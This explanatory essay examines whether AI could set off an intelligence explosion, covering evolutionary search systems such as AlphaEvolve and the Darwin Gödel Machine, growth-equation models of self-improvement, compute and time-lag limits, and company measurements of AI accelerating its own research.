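Researchers can use the principle of evolution without simulating animals. An evolutionary algorithm needs a way to represent candidate solutions, a way to vary them and a score, known as the fitness function. Suppose a courier can carry 10 kilograms and has three parcels to choose from. Parcel A weighs 6 kilograms and pays £30, B weighs 5 and pays £24, and C weighs 5 and pays £23. The score is the total pay, or zero if the load is too heavy. The program starts with two candidates, "A only" and "B only", and makes random changes:

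| Parent | Score | Change | Weight afterwards | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30 | Add B | 11 kg | 0 |
| A only | 30 | Add C | 11 kg | 0 |
| A only | 30 | Remove A | 0 kg | 0 |
| B only | 24 | Add C | 10 kg | 47 |

If the program kept only its best candidate, it would get stuck at £30, because any single change to "A only" makes the load worse. By keeping the weaker "B only" as well, it finds the best load in one step. Three parcels allow only eight combinations, which anyone could check by hand, but fifty parcels allow about $10^{15}$.

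The score matters just as much as the search. If the programmer forgot to include the weight limit in the score, even a perfect search would choose all three parcels, which pay £77 but weigh 16 kilograms, more than the limit allows.

### Digital organisms

Artificial-life researchers tried to let evolution run without a fixed goal. In Tierra, a program from the early 1990s by the biologist Thomas Ray, small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with a program 80 instructions long. Soon there evolved parasites of 45 instructions that used their neighbours' copying code, and then hosts that resisted them, neither of which anybody had designed. After this early burst, major novelties became rare.

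Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, and in none of 50 when they didn't. Evolution built the complex operation out of simpler ones, but only because the researchers rewarded those intermediate steps. They rewarded nine operations in all, so a program that could perform every one could earn no further reward.

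Researchers disagree about why novelty levels off in such worlds. The worlds may be too simple, the runs too small, or the measures of novelty may miss some of what happens. The answer matters for forecasts because more computing power would help with small runs but not with a world that offers nothing new to discover. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to searching a vast space for things that people would find interesting. It notes that recent work uses large AI models to judge what is interesting. These models may sustain novelty, but they learned from people what counts as interesting.

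### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Random changes break most computer programs, so recent systems have a language model propose the changes instead. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known one. A person provides a problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores programs. Google's Gemini models then suggest edits, the evaluator scores each new program, and the better programs go into a database that the models use for their next attempts.

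The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to an AI agent that writes software. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. An agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive. The system usually picks strong agents with few descendants as parents, but it keeps every archived agent available, much as the courier's program kept "B only".

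The results below come from Google DeepMind's first announcement, its follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and Zhang and colleagues. SWE-bench and Polyglot are collections of programming tasks.

| System | Task | Before | After | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 (a method from 1969) | 48 | 15 mutations |
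| AlphaEvolve | A core calculation in training Gemini | Google's existing code | 23% faster | Not reported |
| AlphaEvolve | Share of power-grid problems for which a model finds a workable solution | 14% | Over 88% | Not reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench tasks solved | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot tasks solved | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 |

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in 20 per cent. The company chose which successes to publicise, and neither announcement shows whether the gains levelled off over successive rounds. But outsiders have reproduced part of the performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

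The Darwin Gödel Machine's evidence is more informative because Zhang and colleagues included controls. In one control, the original agent made all the changes without benefiting from any improvement, and gains tapered off quickly. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change held back everything after it. The full system did better than both. Its best agent roughly equalled the best open-source agent people had designed for SWE-bench, but fell short of the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether gains would have continued beyond 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench.

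The Polyglot results also show how scores on the tasks used in a search can overstate an agent's improvement. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but the same agent scored only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Picking the best of many agents on a few tasks partly rewards luck. Much of the improvement was real, however. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model.

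### What people still supply

Both systems depend on people to define success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of problems, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Providing it can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often recognised what they had left out only when they saw the results.

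Mathematics suits evolutionary computation because computers can check many answers. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the score is an upper limit on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrites a program that searches for a smaller upper limit, and each version runs for about five hours. The researchers then verify the result in exact arithmetic to rule out a false record caused by rounding errors. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an AI system has become better at choosing research questions.

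In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also choose the language model, the benchmark and the rules for selecting parents. The machine rewrites only the code around the model, such as its editing tools and its procedure for comparing several attempts. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Measuring descendants is closer to what Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about, and it means that an agent with a mediocre score can count as a good parent.

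### Possibility without an explosion

If the evolutionary argument works, it shows that people can build human-level AI, but not that such an AI would improve itself or that progress would speed up. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the procedure for varying and selecting candidates stays the same however good the candidates become. An intelligence explosion requires the products of the search to improve the search itself, each time by enough to keep progress accelerating.

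AlphaEvolve has made a small start on self-improvement, because it runs on Gemini and has helped to train Gemini. According to Google DeepMind, it sped up one calculation used in training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size, and a model that trains faster isn't necessarily a better designer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, since its improved agents make the next changes and the control without this feature did worse. This is evidence that self-improvement can help over 80 rounds, but not that each gain makes the next one larger. Because its language model is frozen, the agent can improve only through better tools and procedures. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version rewrite the training of its own model. This would remove that limit, but each round would then require the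 time and computing power for a training run.

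## What growth equations require for an explosion

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results leave open how strongly each gain feeds into the next. A growth equation shows how strong that feedback must be for progress to explode. Let $A$ be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and let $t$ be time. Most models start from

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly capability affects its own growth. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $c\,A^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, this rate falls as capability rises, so progress continues but keeps slowing in percentage terms. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the solution is

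$$A(t) = A_0\,(1 - \varepsilon g t)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting capability and $g$ the starting growth rate. The bracket shrinks to zero at time $1/(\varepsilon g)$, when capability becomes infinite. This is singular growth, and the 1960 equation for world population belongs to the same family.

In each column below, capability starts at 1, and its initial growth rate would double it every 4.5 months if that rate stayed constant.

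| Months | ε = −0.5 | ε = −0.01 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 4,100 |
| 24 | 8.1 | 38 | 40 | Infinite at 16.65 months |

The two middle columns stay close together for two years, although one shows exponential growth and the other shows growth that slows forever.

### Where the exponent comes from

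The exponent combines two opposing effects, which the economist Charles Jones put into one equation in 1995. Ord gives it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The return to labour is $\lambda$, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by $2^{\lambda}$. Ord sets $\lambda$ at 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of $A$ divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. With human researchers, growth stays steady only if their number keeps rising, as it did with Moore's law.

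Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let $A$ measure how much AI work a given amount of computing yields. Doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so $L = kA$ for some constant $k$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(kA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta k^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$$

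A rise of 1 per cent in $A$ therefore adds about $\lambda$ per cent to the growth rate through extra labour and takes away about $\beta$ per cent because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Researchers often quote the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ instead, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ is positive. (Ord's own $r$ is the whole exponent, $1+\varepsilon$ in this notation.)

The equation gives a more precise form of Thorstad's objection that ideas are getting harder to find. His evidence shows that $\beta$ is positive, perhaps large, but the equation still explodes if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Diminishing returns therefore can't rule out an explosion until somebody also measures $\lambda$, the return to labour.

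Because $A$ measures efficiency, the model describes AI workers becoming more numerous, not cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure whether the simplification makes $r$ too low or too high. They say that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. Greater intelligence might be worth far more to research than greater numbers, which would raise $r$, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

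### An explosion in 16.65 months

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example with values from a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. These are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $\varepsilon = 0.39$ and $r$ is about 1.39. A starting doubling time of 4.5 months means a growth rate of $\ln 2 / 4.5 = 0.154$ per month, and the equation blows up after

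$$\frac{1}{0.39 \times 0.154} \approx 16.65 \text{ months}$$

Even this date depends on what "doubling time" means. Growth speeds up from the first day, so capability actually doubles for the first time after 3.94 months. If the first doubling really takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes $2^{-0.39} \approx 0.76$ times as long as the one before, the blow-up comes at

$$4.5 + 3.43 + 2.62 + \dots = 19.0 \text{ months}$$

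Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations and say that they are not forecasts.

A larger problem is that $\lambda = 1.40$ exceeds Ord's ceiling of 1. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ stays at 1.01, then $\varepsilon$ is −0.01 and there is no explosion.

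Whether anyone may change $\lambda$ alone depends on how researchers estimated it. Chan and colleagues' model builds on estimates of $r$ by Ho and Whitfill, who used the number of published papers in a field as a proxy for research effort. They compared this with the field's progress in software, for which they had only an average growth rate, not a yearly series. Under steady growth, Jones's equation requires

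$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

If effort grew by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 14 per cent, $r$ would be about 1.4. But $\lambda = 1.4$ with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.7$ with $\beta = 0.5$ would fit those figures equally well. Ho and Whitfill call a $\lambda$ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data can't determine the two exponents separately, and hope the ratio is more reliable.

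So lowering $\lambda$ while keeping $\beta$ fixed discards their ratio, the one part of the estimate that the data might support. If $\lambda$ falls to 1 and the ratio stays the same, $\beta$ falls to 0.72, $\varepsilon$ is 0.28, and the blow-up comes at 23.3 months instead of 16.65. Ord's ceiling delays the explosion in this example but doesn't prevent it.

The ratio is very uncertain, because papers are a crude measure of effort and one field borrows ideas from others, as language models did from computer vision. One estimate that Chan and colleagues quote puts $r$ between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90 per cent probability, so it could easily be above or below 1. The distribution that Li and colleagues chose to match that range gives a 74 per cent chance that $r$ exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance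 of more than ten. Even if an explosion were certain, the average wait would be infinite, because values of $\varepsilon$ just above zero imply enormous delays.

### Computing power as a second input

These calculations also assume that extra labour alone is enough. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a software explosion would have to happen on roughly the chips that already exist. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third. In a standard economic formula, 1 per cent more labour with the same chips then adds only a third of 1 per cent to the research input. This reduces $\lambda$ in the example to 0.47 and $\varepsilon$ to about −0.54, close to the first column of the table. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ also fall below 1.

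How well labour can replace computing power is in dispute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four AI companies. Estimates from the first imply that the two inputs can replace each other. The second model accounts for the need to run some experiments as large as the leading models, and its estimates imply that the inputs are strong complements, so neither is much use without the other.

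With complements, there is a maximum speed. A common formula for the total research input from computing power $K$ and labour $L$, here with equal weights, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

A more negative $\rho$ means that the inputs are harder to substitute for each other. If $K$ stays at 1 and $L$ grows without limit, $F$ never exceeds $2^{5} = 32$ for $\rho = -0.2$, or about 6 for $\rho = -0.4$. This agrees with *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where unlimited superintelligent AI makes software progress about 30 times as fast when $\rho$ is −0.2. Such a limit rules out infinitely fast progress, but 30 times today's pace would still be extraordinary.

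### Why each round has to get shorter

In the growth equation, every improvement immediately contributes to work on the next one. Jones's equation also has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, though Ho and Whitfill point out that no number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time, and some discoveries have to come after others.

Ord therefore models progress in separate rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the rounds to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

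The simplest example of an explosion through shorter generations is Yudkowsky's four-year series from the first section, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI, published a similar model in 1985, in which AI systems take over the research that keeps Moore's law going. In the growth equation, this corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so ideas never get harder to find. The model also leaves out the time needed to manufacture a new generation of chips.

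Ord's theorem covers every model of this kind. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the gain in that round. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The proof is short. Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many rounds, and these must fit into a finite time. The gains must also add up to more than any limit. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that stay too long:

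| Length of round $n$ | Gain per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | Capability squares | Finite at every date |
| 2/n years | Any finite amount | Finite at every date |
| 2/n² years | Capability rises by 1 | Infinite after 3.3 years |
| Half the previous round, starting at 2 years | Capability doubles | Infinite after 4 years |

The second row is very close to the boundary. Its first thousand rounds take 15 years and its first million take 29, so proving that progress was not singular would show very little about what life would be like in year 29.

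The first row shows why doubling times can mislead. If capability starts at 2 and squares every three months, it goes to 4, 16 and then 256. It doubles once in the first round, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then 0.75. These doubling times halve as Solomonoff's do, but capability is finite at every date because each round still takes three months.

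Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process might take decades, and finding better methods for a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can redesign the code around a model within seconds, but he expects such quick loops to run out of improvements if the model never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one such loop, and its rounds took roughly four hours each.

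Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous equation in which improvements take a fixed time $D$ to join the research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\bigl(k\,A(t-D)\bigr)^{\lambda}$$

During any period of length $D$, research labour depends only on capability in the previous period, which is finite. Capability therefore stays finite throughout the new period, and the same reasoning applies to the next. Any fixed delay, however short, thus prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, whatever the value of $r$, provided no other feedback acts instantly.

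If $r$ exceeds 1, growth still becomes very fast in the long run. With $D$ at three months and $r$ at 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a thousandfold since the start would have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later. But the delay slows growth considerably at first. In a numerical solution with the same starting growth rate and constant capability beforehand, capability grows only about tenfold by 16.65 months, when the version without delay reaches infinity. Forethought also cites time lags as a reason to doubt that an explosion would be extremely sudden.

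### Faster than exponential but still finite

In the simple growth equation, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. That is a peculiarity of the equation. Ord gives the example of a measure that rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, capability after $t$ months is roughly

$$A(t) = e^{0.05t^2}$$

This is about 1,300 times the starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it never reaches infinity, because the growth rate is finite at every date. A singularity would require the growth rate to rise without limit as some fixed date approaches.

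Another example is $dA/dt = A \log A$, which makes capability grow as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the group grew. Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, rejected a mathematical singularity in favor of this form because he found it hard to explain "how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

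When generation times are fixed, growth is normally faster than exponential but not singular. Successive growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent are therefore a good reason to look for a feedback loop, but they don't yet justify predicting a date when growth becomes infinite.

### Why measurements so far can't settle it

Suppose that capability grows at a speed $f(A)$, where $f$ can be any positive function. Each small gain $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the total time to reach infinity is

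$$T = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Singular growth requires this integral to be finite. Any range of capability that researchers have measured adds a finite amount, so whether the total is finite depends on the ranges they haven't measured.

In Li and colleagues' example, capability becomes a thousand times as large after 15.5 months. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.39, capability becomes infinite about five weeks later. If $\varepsilon$ instead drops to zero at that point because generation times have reached their minimum, capability keeps doubling every nine days and never becomes infinite. Even error-free measurements of the first 15.5 months would be the same in both cases, so they couldn't show which one would follow. Perfectly exponential growth up to the same level wouldn't rule out a later explosion either.

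Ord still counts growth rates that rise with capability as some evidence for an explosion, and rates that fall as some evidence against. He would also look at how $\varepsilon$ has been changing and how far generation times can shrink, and he suggests that AI companies might have to report the latter. But measurements of AI capability are noisy. If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, a small error can lead us to confuse a slowdown with an explosion, as the two middle columns of the first table show.

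### Detecting acceleration in time

Li and colleagues ask an easier question: how soon could an observer tell that progress was accelerating rather than growing exponentially? They assume that improvements arrive at random moments and that each raises capability by the same proportion $h$. Under steady exponential growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. In an explosion, each one raises the rate of the next, and the logarithm of the rate grows by $\ell = \varepsilon \ln(1+h)$. The number of improvements that an observer must see is approximately

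$$n \approx \left(\frac{12z^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $z$ depends on the acceptable chance of error and is 1.645 for 5 per cent. If each improvement adds 1 per cent and $\varepsilon$ is 0.39, then $\ell$ is 0.00388 and the formula gives 129 improvements. The exact answer is 130. The table shows Li and colleagues' exact results for the same $\varepsilon$ and starting growth rate.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to a verdict | Average time left before the blow-up |
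|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Improvements would thus give useful warning if they were many and small, but almost none if they were few and large. Large improvements also make the date less predictable. Even with every parameter known, the blow-up has a 90 per cent chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months if each improvement adds 1 per cent, but between 9.7 and 31.9 months if each is a doubling.

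The uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining as the date approaches. With doublings, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is less than 2.15 times that doubling time. A government that needed twelve months to prepare and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finishing would have to start while capability took at least 5.6 months to double. In the example, capability takes 4.5 months to double at the outset, so the government would already be late.

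Real observers would do worse than the table suggests. Li and colleagues' observer knows the original rate and the exact size of $\ell$, sees every improvement as it arrives, and needs only to decide whether acceleration began at the start of the record. If the original rate were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If $\ell$ could be any positive number, no fixed number of observations would be enough in every case.

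Nobody knows what to count as one improvement, either. Li and colleagues mention the collection of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model that OpenAI released in October 2026. It held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and its maintainers withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. An observer could count 722 ideas, 719 after the withdrawals, or 372 by treating each family as one idea, or could wait and count only those that mathematicians decide matter.

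### An explosion with a ceiling

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will literally reach infinity. The equation could still describe progress well over a wide range before it fails, as an exponential describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. Progress could be limited by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and some of these limits might be far below those of intelligence itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates software progress that slows as it nears such limits, with computing power held constant. Li and colleagues show that if the rate of improvements levels off, their model never reaches infinity, and they call the singularity "a property of the idealised power law".

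A ceiling can leave most of the practical consequences in place. Suppose that the example with $\varepsilon = 0.39$ holds exactly until capability has grown a thousandfold, then stops:

| Stage | Time with ε = 0.39 | Time with a constant 4.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 9.9 months | 14.9 months |
| From 10 to 100 | 4.0 months | 14.9 months |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 1.6 months | 14.9 months |

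The last stage compresses about fifteen months of progress at the original pace into seven weeks. If the ceiling were a tenfold gain, the whole process would save only five months, which many people might not notice. The height of the ceiling therefore matters much more in practice than whether the equation would go to infinity without one.

Ord thinks the limit on generation time might come first. Progress would then be exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortened each round, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off later. Someone who saw only the second exponential might conclude that no explosion had occurred, because the growth rate was no longer rising.

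AI companies could also hold back growth by assigning AI labour to other work, such as safety research. In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a constant share of this labour only delays the blow-up. Diverting half would move it from 16.65 months to about 44. Diverting a share that rises with capability can prevent it. In the example, growth becomes exponential instead if the share reaches 47 per cent when capability has grown tenfold and 85 per cent when it has grown a thousandfold. But companies would have to divert the most labour when each extra AI researcher added the most capability.

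Even exponential growth can be too fast to manage. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect on its own improvement, $\varepsilon$ would stay at zero and only $c$ would change. Society would then have to absorb what Ord calls "a decade of human-only progress each year".

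## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The growth equations show how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for an explosion, but not how strong it is. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers began trying to measure it. People who say that AI is "building itself" may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence:

- AI assists AI research. A trial could test this by comparing researchers who use AI with researchers who don't.
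- Better AI assists it more. Testing this takes several generations of models, because one large gain doesn't show that the next will be as large.
- The process sustains itself, so progress would keep speeding up even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

No company is likely to keep its number of staff and chips fixed to test the last claim, so the evidence for it has to come from estimates of each step in the feedback loop.

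### What the companies count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues in a personal capacity that this doesn't necessarily mean a similar gain in research. Engineers may test more ideas because code now takes less effort to write, but find good ones about as often as before. If coding takes half of an engineer's day and every line needs as much planning and discussion as before, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that planning doesn't limit coding so strictly or that much of the new code is less valuable than the old.

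In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. The share could also rise because Claude takes over many small jobs, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

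In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called 2026 the year working with coding agents really took off at the company. OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much it benefits, though a company is unlikely to devote so much computing power to something useless.

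Companies also ask their staff how much AI raises their productivity. In a survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. These self-reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey of model use for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made software developers less productive.

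There is less evidence that better AI assists more, but some of it is fairly direct. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's. Models from 2025 did better than the staff half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail at complex debugging. Together, these results strongly support the first claim and give the second some support, though most of them come from companies that sell the models.

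### The limits of METR's time horizon

Researchers need a measure of AI capability to test whether more capable systems help more. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half of the time. A two-hour horizon means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

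The method works only if the collection includes enough tasks that the system fails. Suppose a model completes nearly every task up to 16 hours long, and only five tasks are longer. Completing three of those five instead of two would move the 50 per cent point from below their typical length to above it, so one lucky run can shift the result by many hours. METR ran into this problem in the spring of 2026, when it could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in May that measurements above that length were unreliable with its current tasks. A missing or uncertain horizon for the newest models therefore isn't evidence that progress has stopped or accelerated sharply.

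Longer tasks would solve this problem, but they are expensive to build and to time. Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would show only what AI can do on tasks with clear answers, not how much it speeds up a laboratory's discoveries.

### The loop from algorithms to capabilities and back

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that effect by splitting the loop into links. They start with algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles when a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Higher efficiency gives more capable models, $C$. These help researchers find further improvements in efficiency, which arrive at a speed $\dot{A}$. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. For self-sustaining acceleration, the total must satisfy

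$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below one because ideas get harder to find. The product is the indirect effect, in which discoveries lead to better models and those models help produce new discoveries. The total is above one exactly when $\varepsilon$ in the growth equation is positive.

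Cunningham and colleagues then rearrange the condition into three factors that someone could measure:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from efficiency} > 1$$

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power used for experiments. The return to research is the ratio $r$ from the growth equations, efficiency growth divided by effort growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. Each doubling of efficiency must then bring a doubling of research effort, or percentage growth will slow.

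For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points. In the logarithmic units of the formula, this is an elasticity of 6.5. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, a doubling of efficiency also adds 4.5 points, and those points together have to double research effort. The gain needed from each point is

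$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured that gain. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's engineers reported, the average gain per point was

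$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9 \text{ per cent}$$

This is below 15 per cent, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration had not yet begun. They also think the gain per point is rising.

### How far the inputs can move the answer

The 9 per cent is based on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are measured up to Opus 4.8. And a fourfold gain for engineers isn't a fourfold gain in research effort, because computing power for experiments is a large part of that effort and AI doesn't multiply the number of chips. The mismatch between models could make the loop look either stronger or weaker than it is, but the other two problems make it look stronger.

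Other inputs could move the result the other way. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The table changes one input at a time. "Loop strength" is the product of the three factors, and the process sustains itself when that product is above 1.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength |
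|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, but labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

One change, well within the published estimates, is enough to move the loop across the threshold. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. If AI's share of research spending is already large and growing as fast as OpenAI's figures suggest, effort is more than tripling each year. The return to research would then be lower, so each point would have to bring more than 15 per cent.

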